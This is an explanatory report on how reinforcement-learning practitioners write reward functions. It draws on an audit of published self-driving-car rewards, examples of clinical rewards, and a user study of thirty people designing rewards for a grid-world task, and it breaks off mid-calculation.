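# How practitioners write reward functions: evidence from user studies and audits

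## What a reward function is and what its writer decides

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and reward. The program acts, receives a number after each action, and gradually changes its behaviour to increase the total. The rule that produces the numbers is the reward function. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to train Go programs, robot arms, simulated cars and, more recently, large language models. Somebody has to write the reward function, usually as a few lines of code, and those lines determine what the training aims for. Academic treatments often take the function as given.

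### Reward, return and discounting

The agent is the program being trained. At each step it receives a description of its situation, called the state, and chooses an action. Its surroundings then change, and it receives a reward and a new state. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares automated methods for writing rewards, gives the example of a robot arm that has to pick up a cube and hold it at a target height for two seconds. The state might consist of the angles of the arm's joints and the position of the cube, and an action would be a set of motor commands. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. For every state, it gives the action to take or a probability for each possible action.

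Training does not aim at the highest reward on each step. It aims at the highest return, which is the sum of the rewards over a whole run, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = Σ γᵗrₜ

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. A reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent of its full value when γ = 0.9 and about 90 per cent when γ = 0.99. Most tasks involve chance, so training uses the expected return, an average over possible runs. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return.

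Suppose the cube reward gives 10 for a completed hold, which ends the run, and 0.3 for each earlier step on which the gripper touches the cube, to guide the arm towards the hold. An arm that does the job touches the cube for twenty steps and completes the hold on the next. With γ = 0.99, its return from the first touch is about 13.6, of which 8.2 comes from the hold. An arm that touches the cube forever, in a run with no time limit, collects 0.3 / (1 − 0.99) = 30, so the optimal policy is never to complete the hold. With γ = 0.9, doing the job is better, with a return of about 3.9 against 3.0 for touching forever. The two returns are equal at γ = 0.97. The optimal policy therefore depends on γ, which a reader could miss by looking only at the two rewards, since one is over thirty times the other.

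### Task metric, designed reward and intended reward

The task metric is the measure of success that the designer cares about. For the cube it is the share of attempts that end in a two-second hold, so eight successes in ten give a score of 0.8. The designed reward is the function that somebody actually wrote and on which the agent trains; in the same example, it is a sum of payments for reaching the cube, lifting it and holding it. Singh, Lewis and Barto drew this distinction in 2009, and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* puts the resulting problem in a formula:

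R* ∈ arg max E[F(A(R))], taken over all candidate rewards R

A(R) is the policy that a given learning procedure produces when trained on reward R, and F is the task metric. The best reward is the one whose trained policy scores highest on F, regardless of how much return the agent earns under R. A designed reward may therefore give credit for things that F ignores and still be a good choice for a particular learner.

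The intended reward is the function that would express what the designer wants in every situation, including those that nobody thought of, and nobody has it written down. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, treat it as unobservable and try to approximate it from choices between imagined outcomes. The intended reward has to rank gambles as the people concerned would, so the sizes of the numbers matter as well as their order. In his lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox gives an example with three drives: one that succeeds (return 10), one in which the car never leaves its parking place (0) and one that ends in a crash (−50). These returns are in the right order, but a policy that succeeds nine times in ten and crashes the tenth time has an expected return of 4. That is higher than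 the return for staying parked, which the people concerned may well prefer.

The task metric can also fail to capture the intended reward. An arm that jerks about while holding the cube for two seconds succeeds by the metric, but a person standing next to it might not consider that a success. Some tasks may have no single intended reward. In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) point out that passengers, pedestrians, manufacturers and regulators all have a stake in how a car drives, and that how much weight each group should get differs between vehicles and regions.

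### Why writers do not simply reward success

The obvious reward is the task metric itself, which is 1 for success and 0 otherwise. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) observe in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that practitioners rarely use such sparse rewards, because agents can have difficulty learning from them. For example, an untrained robot arm moving at random will almost never hold a cube in the air for two seconds. Nearly every attempt therefore scores 0, and the learning algorithm has no basis for ranking one failed attempt above another.

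The same obstacle arises in training language models, where a grader (a test, a rubric or a judging model) scores each attempt at a task. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the field for the research group Epoch AI, explain that common algorithms learn by comparing several attempts at one task, so the model learns nothing from a task it always fails or always solves. Several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3 per cent, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A batch of 128 attempts contains at least one success about 92 per cent of the time if the success rate is 2 per cent, but only about 1 per cent of the time if it is one in ten thousand.

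Delay adds a second difficulty. Much of the value of a car journey depends on whether the car arrives, and after minutes or hours of driving it is hard to tell which of many thousands of small actions deserve credit.

Writers therefore turn to denser rewards, which give some reward on many steps or partial credit, but which follow the writer's goal less faithfully. Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 50 papers that train models to write, repair or test code in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*. They judge that, where tests exist, running the program against them gives the most faithful signal, but a sparse one. Some of the projects add a score for resemblance to a reference solution, although a program can closely resemble the reference and still not work.

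Sparse rewards sometimes work. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo trained on +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing in between. It won and lost often because it had first learned from human games and then practised against earlier versions of itself, advantages that the arm with the cube lacks.

### The decisions, in order

The writer first decides which outcomes to reward. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, recommend listing every objective and asking why each one matters until the answers stop changing. For a car, "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" both turn out to be ways of saving time. The writer then needs a measure for each objective. Trip duration in seconds measures time well, but the measures for other objectives are less exact. Shi and Knox suggest peak acceleration or jerk for collisions and a passenger satisfaction score for discomfort.

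Next come the numbers. Written rewards are very often weighted sums,

R = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_dφ_d

where each φ is a measured outcome and each w its weight. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use the example of setting lockdown rules in a pandemic, where the outcomes might be the share of the population in critical condition, the severity of the rules and the capacity of hospitals. The weights then say how much extra severity a given fall in critical cases is worth. Few people have an answer to that ready in their heads. The discount factor and the conditions under which a run ends belong to this decision as well, since in the cube example a change of γ alone turned a bad reward into a workable one.

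The third decision is whether to add hints, which are extra rewards for behaviour the writer thinks will lead to success, such as the 0.3 for touching the cube. The last decision is when to stop. Writers train an agent, watch what it does, change the reward and train again until they decide the result is good enough. There seems to be no agreed test for this. Knox and colleagues looked for formal documentation of how practitioners evaluate a reward and found none. They had the impression that people mostly judge the trained policies by eye and think about which part of the reward might be causing what they dislike.

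Real work is less orderly than this sequence. Shi and Knox, like Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, propose procedures that people could follow rather than describing what people do on their own. A writer who sees a bad policy may go back to any of the earlier decisions, or change several at once.

### The textbook advice

In their standard textbook on reinforcement learning, Sutton and Barto say that the reward should specify "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved", as quoted by Booth and colleagues. In chess, this means rewarding the win and not captured pieces, since an agent rewarded for captures may collect pieces and lose the game. Russell and Norvig give nearly the same advice in their general textbook on artificial intelligence. On this view, reward writers who know something useful about how to do the task should put it in the agent's starting policy or in its initial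 estimates of how much return each state will lead to.

A writer who followed the rule would have no third decision to make, and would revise the reward only on finding that it measured the outcome badly. The reasoning behind the rule is sound, as the cube example illustrates, but the rule is less helpful to a writer who does not know how to measure the outcome. Knox and colleagues count four paragraphs on that situation in Sutton and Barto's book. Sutton and Barto also make an exception to the rule themselves. Booth and colleagues note that for one of their agents, Dyna-Q+, Sutton and Barto replace the reward r with r + κ√τ. The added bonus grows with the time τ since the agent last tried a given move, which encourages it to explore. A hint for reaching the cube sooner has much the same purpose, although the bonus is arguably part of the learning algorithm and leaves the task unchanged.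 A writer who can edit only the reward function has to put such a hint there.

### What kinds of evidence exist

Evidence on what writers do comes from four kinds of study, none of them large. Surveys are the simplest. Booth and colleagues asked 24 expert practitioners about their most recent reward function, and 92 per cent reported designing it by trial and error. Such a survey gives a fair idea of how common a habit is among those asked, but it cannot show whether the habit did any harm, and it depends on people remembering their own work correctly.

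Observing design sessions gives more direct evidence of how people write rewards. The same team gave 30 people, all but one of them students, an hour each to train an agent on a small grid-world task, and recorded what they tried and said. Because the researchers had fixed the task metric, they could check whether each reward led to the right behaviour. This is the study's great strength, but the researchers acknowledge that in many real tasks nobody can state the metric, and that one small task may not represent others. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) reports a smaller study in which 11 practitioners chose between ready-made rewards to suit another person's preferences, so it offers evidence of how people judge rewards but very little of how they write them.

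Audits examine rewards from real projects. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on self-driving cars and, for ten of them, tried to establish the full reward, mostly by writing to the authors. According to Knox, nine of the ten papers left out details of the problem that the team learned only from this correspondence. Auditors can find flaws that a reward's writers missed, but they see the final version and seldom the discarded drafts, and they have to infer what the writers wanted. The findings also depend on which papers the reviewers include. Masud and colleagues left out papers that used a generic success signal without analysing it, so we cannot learn from their review how often people who train models on code are content with plain pass or fail.

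Interviews can provide information that the other methods cannot, such as how companies that publish little about their training go about it. The 18 people who spoke or wrote to Barber and Denain came from AI laboratories and from startups that sell training tasks to the laboratories. They can describe what worries them and what their customers ask for, but outsiders cannot check these accounts against the rewards themselves, and some interviewees have a product to sell.

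### Reading a reward backwards

It is harder to infer what a writer wanted from a written reward function, which some methods attempt automatically, when the writer has added hints and tuned the numbers until a particular agent learns. A reward term may then reflect something the writer wanted, a guess about how the agent should achieve it, or a fix for a problem in an earlier training run. If writers kept to the textbook rule, the task would be fairly easy, since each term would reflect something they valued.

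In a task studied by Singh, Lewis and Barto, an agent must quench its thirst before it can eat, and the metric counts only the time it spends not hungry. The best reward they found, which Booth and colleagues reproduce, gives 1.0 when the agent is fed and thirsty and 0.5 when it is fed and not thirsty. These values were chosen because agents trained on them did well, not because the designers wanted the agent to be thirsty. The designers found the reward through an exhaustive computer search. A person who revises a reward by trial and error does a similar search by hand, with far fewer candidates.

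## Choosing what to reward: an audit of published rewards for self-driving cars

Choosing what to reward a self-driving car for is hard because so many outcomes matter, from arriving on time to sparing the passengers a rough ride. Driving is also the field where outsiders have most closely examined the choices of reward writers. Knox and colleagues collected every paper on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars that they could find in the leading robotics and machine learning venues, which gave them 13, and added six from respected venues devoted to driving. They say they chose ten of the 19 arbitrarily to examine closely. They wrote to each of these papers' authors to ask for the complete reward, the discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions that end a run. An appendix presents all ten rewards in one format and shows the calculations so that readers can check them.

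The ten papers date from 2017 to 2020, and nearly all of them describe training cars in simulators. The audit therefore describes how researchers write rewards, and may not describe what a company does before it puts a car on the road.

### Eight checks

Knox and colleagues propose eight checks that anyone can apply to a written reward. A reward that fails any of the first five is flawed, while failing one of the last three is only a warning.

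1. **Shaping.** Mark every term that rewards a way of driving and not an outcome, such as keeping to the middle of the lane. The reward fails unless its writer used a method that provably does no harm, or has a persuasive argument that the term is safe.
2. **Preference order.** Choose two drives that nearly everyone would rank the same way and work out the return of each. The better drive should have the higher return.
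3. **Risk.** Find the success rate at which a gamble and a safe alternative have the same expected return, and compare it with the risk that people accept.
4. **Loopholes.** If a trained agent keeps doing something unwanted, work out the return of such a run, and then of the same run with as little changed as possible to remove the behaviour. If the first return is higher, the reward encourages the behaviour.
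5. **Missing outcomes.** List everything that matters about the task and look for outcomes that no term measures.
6. **Double counting.** Look for two terms that measure the same thing. A collision penalty and a penalty for repair costs, for example, both charge for the same dent.
7. **Trial and error.** Ask whether the writer changed the reward until one particular agent behaved well. The reward may then suit that agent and no other.
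8. **Incomplete description.** Check that the paper gives the reward, the discount factor, the conditions that end a run and the length of a time step.

Whether a check counts as proof or as a warning is partly a matter of judgement. Knox and colleagues counted missing outcomes among the warnings in an earlier preprint, but moved that check to the first group in the published version. The second and third checks are the most useful to someone writing a reward function who has not trained anything yet, because both can be done by hand with only a few assumptions about a typical drive.

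Thirteen of the 19 papers clearly used shaping, and all eight research teams that described their process tuned the reward by trial and error.

### A crash halfway or a parked car

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking place. They presume that any stakeholder would prefer the parked car. The comparison is possible for nine of the ten rewards (a collision appears to be impossible in the tenth paper's task), and seven of those nine give the crashing car the higher return.

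One of the seven rewards comes from a 2019 paper by Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka, in which a simulated car learns to get through a roundabout. Each step lasts a tenth of a second. The car receives a reward equal to its speed in metres per second, which is highest at 5, minus a time penalty of 0.1. The penalty is 10 for a collision and 1 for leaving the lane. A car moving at 5 metres per second therefore gains 4.9 per step and makes up for a collision in about two steps. If it leaves its lane and crashes halfway along a 125-metre route, it has driven for 125 steps and its return is 125 × 4.9 − 11 = 601.5. A parked car loses 0.1 on each of 500 steps until time runs out, for a return of −50.

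The table lists the returns for all nine rewards under the auditors' assumptions. Each reward has its own scale, so returns can be compared only within a row.

| Task | Crash halfway | Parked | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |
| Left turn at an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Town driving, the CARLA simulator's first reward | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
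| Town driving after learning by imitation | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Town driving with a separate motion planner | 174.8 | −3,711 | 549.6 |
| Town driving with traffic lights | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Motorway driving with overtaking | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
| Racing game | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |

The first figure in the table differs from the one printed in the audit's appendix, which gives −515.71 for a crash in the crowd. The printed figure leaves out the part of the penalty that grows with speed. With that part included, the terms of the reward add up to about −2,342, and only that value produces the rest of the printed calculation. The parked car scores higher with either figure.

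All seven rewards that fail still rank a completed drive above a crash, so a car that could drive perfectly would have no reason to crash under any of them. But they also rank setting off and crashing above waiting, which matters when the car cannot drive safely, for example because of fog or because it has not learned enough.

### How much risk a reward allows

As the three drives in Knox's lecture illustrated, a reward can put the outcomes in the right order and still allow far too many crashes. The third check treats setting off as a gamble in which the car arrives with probability p and otherwise crashes halfway. Driving and staying parked are equally good when

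G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

where G is the return. The value of p that solves the equation is called the indifference point. With the lecture's returns of 10 for success, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash, this gives

0 = 10p − 50(1 − p)

60p = 50

p = 5/6

Driving therefore has the higher expected return whenever the car arrives more than five times in six. To compare this with human drivers, Knox and colleagues convert it into a distance:

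distance per collision = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × route length

The fraction p / (1 − p) is the number of completed routes per crash, here 5, and the 0.5 is the half route that the car covers before crashing. The sum is 5.5 route lengths per collision. On a 10-kilometre route, the reward favours driving even if the car crashes about every 56 kilometres.

Only the rewards for the crowd and the left turn have an indifference point. The left turn's is almost the same as the example's, with p at 0.835, or one collision every 5.6 routes. The route is a turn of only about 20 metres, so this is 0.11 kilometres per collision. For the crowd, p is 0.962 and the distance per collision is 1.02 kilometres. Under the other seven rewards, driving scores higher than staying parked even for a car that crashes every time.

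To compare the rewards with human drivers, Knox and colleagues used police-reported collisions among American drivers of different ages. They also roughly estimated the risk for a drunk driver aged 16 or 17 by multiplying the sober risk by 37. None of the nine rewards requires safer driving than the drunk teenager's. A car that crashes about 2,000 times as often as that teenager would be acceptable under even the strictest reward, the one for driving through a crowd.

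That ratio implies that the drunk teenager drives roughly 2,000 kilometres per collision, or about 200 routes of 10 kilometres each. If success is still worth 10 and staying parked 0, the return for a crash would have to be about −2,000, instead of −50, for driving to beat staying parked only when the car is at least that safe. For the standard of a sober driver of the same age, it would have to be about −74,000. Few people would arrive at such a number by comparing how bad a crash feels with a successful trip.

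Kilometres per collision is a harsh measure for the shorter tasks, because human averages include long stretches of empty road, whereas the left turn consists entirely of the dangerous part. But a car that hits something on every fifth or sixth turn would be unacceptable, so the reward is still flawed even when collisions are counted per turn.

### Would a larger penalty stop the car from moving?

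One objection to penalties this large is that they can stop a car from learning to drive. An untrained car crashes nearly every time it moves. If the penalty for a crash is 2,000 and the reward for completing a route is 10, the car soon learns that, at its current skill, it scores higher by standing still. It then stops moving and gets no further practice. On this view, the low penalties in the audited papers are a practical necessity.

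Later work gives the objection some support. *DriveMind* (2025) compares many driving rewards, including one that only penalizes collisions. With that reward, the car ended up at nearly zero speed. This is weak evidence about the size of penalties, because standing still is the best policy when nothing rewards progress. Another reward in the comparison provides stronger evidence. It gave credit for smooth driving but had large safety penalties, and it often made the car too cautious.

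Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) say in *CaRL* that the collision penalty must be small enough that a car early in training does not end up worse off by starting to drive. Their reward gives up to 100 points for completing the route, and a collision ends the run and subtracts 1 point. A car that crashes halfway without other faults collects about 49 points and a parked car 0, so this reward also fails the second check. The benchmark's driving score, which the reward follows, fails it too. That score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor that shrinks with each infraction, so a car that crashes halfway gets a positive score and a parked car gets zero. Matching a reward to such a metric also copies the metric's trade-off between progress and the risk of a crash.

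Knox and colleagues suggest two ways around the problem. One is to start with a policy that already drives reasonably well, so that moving does not nearly always end in a crash. The other is to fix the true reward at an acceptable level of risk, start training with a much smaller collision penalty, and raise it to its true value as the car improves. They also point out that no permanently low penalty would be right throughout training, because how low it must be to permit practice depends on how well the car drives at the time. They argue that the definition of the task should not depend on the learner's current skill.

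The audit tests neither proposal and leaves that to future work. Jaeger and colleagues describe two cases that lend some support to the first. In one, earlier researchers trained a car with penalties for collisions and for leaving the road but no reward for progress, and it still learned to drive. It had also learned by imitating human drivers, although the simulator helped too, because other cars in the replayed traffic would run into a stationary one. In the other, Jaeger and colleagues used a reward that had worked badly in CARLA because the car tended not to drive, but it worked well in nuPlan, a simulator built on recorded traffic, where each run starts with the car already moving at a human driver's speed. A good start can evidently keep a car from learning to stay still, but neither case shows that it would do so with a crash penalty of −2,000 or −74,000.

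### Outcomes nobody rewarded

For the fifth check, Knox and colleagues drew up their own list of what matters: progress to the destination, time spent driving, collisions, obeying the law, fuel consumption, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on the world outside the car. All ten rewards omit at least one of these. They most often include time, collisions and progress, and the reward for the left turn includes only these three. A reward like this gives a car no incentive to avoid braking hard or accelerating sharply, unless doing so delays it or causes a collision.

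Adding the missing terms is harder than noticing that they are missing. Even progress is hard to reward well. If the reward is proportional to the distance covered along the route, a taxi that always stops halfway receives the same average reward as one that completes half its trips and cancels the others before setting off. Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second taxi. They also mention that a driver who brakes later than a passenger would like can frighten the passenger even when the ride is safe and the measured outcomes are fine. One way to combine such different things is to express them all in money. Governments already put prices on some of them. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020.

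*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) advises including only the terms that a given task needs, because too many terms make tuning harder, send conflicting signals and obscure the main goal. A missing term for fuel probably does little harm in a simulated left turn that takes four seconds. So the audit's least worrying result is that all ten rewards failed the fifth check. Because every reward failed it, the check cannot separate careless choices from sensible simplifications, and the auditors drew up the list of eight outcomes themselves.

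### Details left out of the papers

Of the ten papers, only Liang and colleagues (2018) gave all the details required by the eighth check. These details can change what a reward encourages as much as the weights can. For example, if a car earns points for speed on every step, halving the length of a step doubles what it earns per second, while the penalty for a collision stays the same. A reader who doesn't know the length of a step therefore can't tell how the reward for speed compares with the penalty for a collision.

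The time limit also affects how many collisions a reward tolerates. In the left-turn task, the car loses 0.01 points on every step of a fifth of a second. The audit's calculation uses the version with a 20-second limit, but the same paper has a version with a 60-second limit, in which obstacles block the car's view. A car that stays put until the end then loses 3 points instead of 1. If a successful turn still takes four seconds, the indifference point falls from 0.835 to 0.65, and the reward allows a collision every 2.4 routes instead of every 5.6. The reward therefore tolerates more collisions in the version where the car can see less, even though the weights are the same.

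Knox and colleagues wrote to authors for missing details but did not always get them. The first author of the motorway paper did not know how much simulated time a step represented and had no access to the length of the route, so Knox and colleagues had to assume 30 steps per second and one kilometre. They suspect that papers with incomplete descriptions also tend to have worse rewards, but they have not tested this.

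### How far to trust the counts

Knox and colleagues acknowledge that much of the audit rests on judgement. They decided which reward terms counted as shaping and assumed speeds and route lengths where the papers gave none. They also left out discounting, although nearly all the papers used it in training. They invite readers to try other assumptions and expect the overall results to hold.

They mostly do. With the roundabout paper's discount factor of 0.99 per decision, the crash has a return of about 520 and the parked car about −29, so the crash still ranks higher. In most of the failing rewards, the gap is so wide that no reasonable change to the speed or the route would close it.

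The town-driving reward with a separate motion planner is an exception. It penalises any difference between the car's actual and desired speeds, and the parked car scores badly because the auditors assumed a desired speed of 60 kilometres per hour throughout. But the agent sets the desired speed itself, by actions that raise or lower it by a fixed percentage. If nothing stops the agent from lowering it almost to zero, the penalty nearly disappears. The stationary car still collects points for its distance from other vehicles, and on an empty road its return by the time limit is about 2,290, which is higher than the return for the crash and the 550 for a successful drive. The reward is still flawed, but the flaw is that it overvalues standing still, which is nearly the opposite of what the audit reports.

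The auditors mark the racing game as an exception because it has no bearing on road safety. Of the other eight rewards, six rank the crash above the parked car, or five if the agent can lower its desired speed as described. The sample is small and the papers are now six to nine years old, so these fractions are a poor estimate of the share of bad rewards in the field today. They do show that researchers and referees at leading venues could overlook an error that a few lines of arithmetic would reveal.

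### Later reviews of driving rewards

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) comes closest to a second audit. It sorts the terms of published driving rewards into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. Nine of the papers reviewed left out comfort, and the rewards consistently omitted fuel and other costs. A dozen papers used a flat penalty for collisions, so a slow bump is penalised as heavily as hitting a pedestrian at speed. Most of the papers added the terms together, and none adjusted the reward to the car's surroundings, such as a city street or a motorway.

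These findings agree with the audit but do not independently confirm it, since at least seven of the papers are in both samples. Abouelazm and colleagues found no framework for validating a reward other than the eight checks, but they consider it impractical to establish by hand whether a reward encourages unwanted behaviour in a domain as complex as driving. That objection is fair for loopholes, which can turn up anywhere, but it has less force against comparing the reward for crashing with the reward for staying parked, which takes a few minutes.

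*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers a larger and more recent sample of about 100 papers that use CARLA. Its table of reward terms lists 72 papers with a collision term and 38 that penalise distance from the middle of the lane or the planned path. Only 26 reward reaching the goal, though others reward progress along the way. Four penalise jerk, the sudden changes in acceleration that passengers feel, and the table has no row for fuel. The habits that Knox and colleagues criticised under the first and fifth checks thus seem to have persisted. The table does not give the sizes of the terms, so we cannot tell from it how many of these rewards favour a crash over staying parked.

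Individual papers from 2026 show the same mixture. The reward in *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds up progress along the lane, speed, a penalty for straying from the lane's centre and a final reward or penalty. The penalty for straying is shaping. Progress and speed overlap, since a car that moves faster along the lane also makes more progress on each step. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trains one car on a simple reward for reaching goals, avoiding collisions and staying on the road, and another on a longer list that includes comfort and lane-centring, and it prints the coefficients for both. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) lists unwanted risk tolerance and preference orders that conflict with human judgement among the known difficulties of writing driving rewards by hand.

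A recent case also illustrates the fourth check, with a kind of loophole that the audit did not find. Jaeger and colleagues retrained Roach, a widely used driving system that rewards the car for matching a speed computed by hand-written rules. That speed is zero at a red light, so a waiting car receives the full reward at every step with no risk of a collision. Lights in CARLA are red most of the time. In some training runs, the car learned to stay put when the light turned green and wait for the next red. In many of these runs it later stopped doing this, but the trained cars still slowed down as they approached a green light.

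### Health care

Knox and colleagues suspect that the same flaws are common in other applications of reinforcement learning, though they have only anecdotal evidence. A bad reward could do serious harm in health care, where researchers train policies that recommend treatments. There appears to be no audit of clinical rewards that analyzes returns as the driving audit does. *medR* (2026) comes closest, with a short summary of earlier work that concludes that most clinical rewards rely on proxy measures with little grounding in medicine, but it does not count them.

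Published examples suggest that at least some of the flaws recur. Several research groups have trained policies for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (2024) gives 15 points when a patient is discharged and −15 when a patient dies, which puts the main outcomes in the right order. To stabilise training, it also adds smaller rewards at each step for changes in an organ failure score and in blood lactate. *medDreamer* (2025) combines survival with the same two measurements. Under the first check, these additions count as shaping, so designers need a reason to think they are safe.

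The lactate term, −2 × tanh(change in lactate), shows why. Tanh flattens large changes, so a rise of 5 units in one step subtracts about 2.0 points, hardly more than a rise of 2 does. A fall of 1 unit adds about 1.5. If a patient's lactate jumps by 5 and then falls by 1 on each of the next five steps, it is back at its starting level, yet this term has added about 5.6 points, more than a third of the reward for survival. A treatment policy may not be able to produce this pattern, but the calculation is as easy as the one for the parked car, and it shows that the function can reward instability.

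Rewards can also count the same outcome twice. *Reinforcement Learning to Prevent Acute Care Events Among Medicaid Populations* describes a policy that chooses support for patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes. The reward subtracts points for emergency visits and hospital stays, and also adds points for avoiding them. It adds further points for choosing a type of support that matches the patient's main area of risk, which rewards a method rather than a result.

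Clinical researchers are less able than driving researchers to find such errors by watching what happens. A simulated car that waits at green lights does no harm, and its designers can see the mistake. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) notes that treatment policies learn from existing records because trying new actions on patients is unsafe, and that their behaviour therefore depends heavily on the reward. Checks that need no trained agent would be more useful in a hospital than in a simulator.

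## Assigning numbers to states: a study of thirty researchers and students

Unlike Knox and colleagues, who audited finished rewards, Booth and colleagues watched people choose the numbers. They compared what participants said about the numbers with the behaviour those numbers would produce.

### The participants and their hour

The 30 participants came from four American research universities. Seventeen were PhD students, seven were advanced undergraduates, five were master's students doing research, and one was a postdoctoral researcher. Booth and colleagues call the participants experts. Participants had to have researched reinforcement learning methods, used them in research, or passed a course that covered the subject in depth.

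Participants worked in a Jupyter notebook, a page that combines code with its results. They chose the reward function, the discount factor, the learning algorithm and its settings, and talked aloud as they worked. The experimenter took detailed notes and occasionally asked an open question to keep them talking. Everyone had to train at least three agents, though they could train the same one three times. Five minutes before the end, they submitted their best combination of reward and learner, then answered five prepared questions.

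Each participant received $40. The research team promised another $10 to anyone whose combination ranked in the top ten for cumulative performance when the team trained an agent on it. The bonus gave people a reason to try hard, but it may also have encouraged them to favour fast learning over a reward that is right in every version of the task.

Booth and colleagues wrote a short summary of every statement in the session transcripts, 990 in all, then condensed these into 212 detailed themes and finally into ten broad ones. Participants made their choices by reasoning, testing hypotheses, following intuition, trying values at random or relying on folklore, and they often switched between these methods. One participant had heard that the scale of the rewards was important, while another reasoned that the scale had to be large because the agent might see only a little food.

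### Hungry Thirsty

The task, called Hungry Thirsty, is a version of the one for which Singh, Lewis and Barto found their reward by computer search. The agent moves on a square grid with a few walls, with food in one corner and water in another. On each step it moves one square, eats or drinks. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step. It can eat only on the food square and only when it is not thirsty. On every step it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. A run lasts 200 steps, and the task metric is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry. A good agent eats until it becomes thirsty, walks to the water, drinks and walks back to the food.

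The reward depends only on whether the agent is hungry and whether it is thirsty, so a participant had to choose just four numbers:

[hungry and thirsty, hungry only, thirsty only, neither]

A reward function that copies the metric is [0, 0, 1, 1]. Any of the available algorithms could learn from this reward, but nearly all the participants added hints to it.

There are 12 ways to put food and water in different corners. The program picked one at random whenever a participant trained a new agent, and a good reward had to work for all 12. The first 12 participants had a six-by-six grid. Booth and colleagues saw them struggling and gave the remaining 18 a four-by-four grid.

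### Rewards that failed when the food was far away

Booth and colleagues tested each submitted reward with value iteration, which computes an approximately optimal policy from the complete rules of the task. It updates its estimate of the return from each state until the estimates hardly change. Because it needs no training runs, a bad result cannot be due to an unlucky or badly tuned learner. For each placement of food and water, the researchers computed one policy from the participant's reward and discount factor and another from the metric, with a discount factor of 0.99. They ran both policies for 100 test episodes and counted the reward as valid for that placement if the two scored the same on the metric.

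| Grid | Participants | Valid when food and water were close | Valid when they were farthest apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 12 | 10 (5 steps apart) | 4 (16 steps apart) |
| 4 × 4 | 18 | 15 (3 steps apart) | 10 (9 steps apart) |
| Both | 30 | 25 (83%) | 14 (47%) |

Sixteen of the 30 participants (53 per cent) submitted a reward that failed to encode the task, even though they had only four numbers to choose and already knew the metric.

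The test only sorts rewards into valid and invalid. A reward fails whether its optimal policy loses a few steps of eating or never eats at all, so the 53 per cent does not measure how bad the failures were. The two invalid rewards that Booth and colleagues discuss in detail are serious failures, in which the agent settles at the water and starves.

Participants could also easily have missed the problem. Food and water are in opposite corners in only four of the 12 possible placements. If all placements are equally likely, someone who trained a single agent on their final reward had a two-in-three chance of seeing it on an easier placement. Value iteration covered every placement, which participants didn't have time to do by training agents.

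### Scoring states by how good they look

The transcripts suggest a reason for the failures. Twenty-five participants (83 per cent) explained their numbers by how good or bad each state was in itself. Participant P28, for example, gave −1 to being both hungry and thirsty because it was the worst state, 1 to being neither because it was the best, and −0.25 to being only hungry. For being only thirsty, P28 said, "I'll just assign some arbitrary small value."

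In myopic scoring, the writer ranks the states and assigns numbers in that order, without working out what the numbers will add up to over a run. But the agent maximises the sum, so how long it can remain in a state matters as much as that state's number. Only nine participants (30 per cent) mentioned rewards accumulating or how often the agent would visit each state.

P25 also scored the states one by one, decided that not being thirsty was better than not being hungry, and arrived at the reward [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0]. Its best and worst states are the obvious ones, but Booth and colleagues found that its optimal policy is to drink forever.

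They conclude that this neglect of accumulation was the main cause of invalid rewards, based on their reading of the transcripts rather than a comparison of failure rates. The totals show that it cannot be the whole explanation. Of the thirty participants, 25 scored states by how good they looked and 14 submitted a valid reward, so at least nine did both. At least four of the nine people who mentioned accumulation also scored states myopically at some point in the hour. Myopic scoring does no harm in this task if the writer cares only about hunger, because the metric itself is a score for each state. It can produce an invalid reward when the writer also gives credit for not being thirsty.

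The counts are also uncertain because they rely on what participants said aloud. Someone who worked out a sum silently would be missing from the nine, and someone who described a first draft by how good each state looked would count among the 25 even if they reasoned differently later.

### P23's reward, worked through

Participant P23's reward was [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0]. It punishes the worst state slightly, rewards the best one most and puts the other two about halfway between. Booth and colleagues found it valid when food and water were on adjacent corners, but not when they were as far apart as possible. A rough calculation of the average reward per step explains why.

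Suppose the agent stays at the water and drinks whenever it is thirsty. Thirst takes ten steps to arrive on average, and one drink ends it. In every 11 steps, the agent is hungry only for ten and both hungry and thirsty for one, so its average reward is

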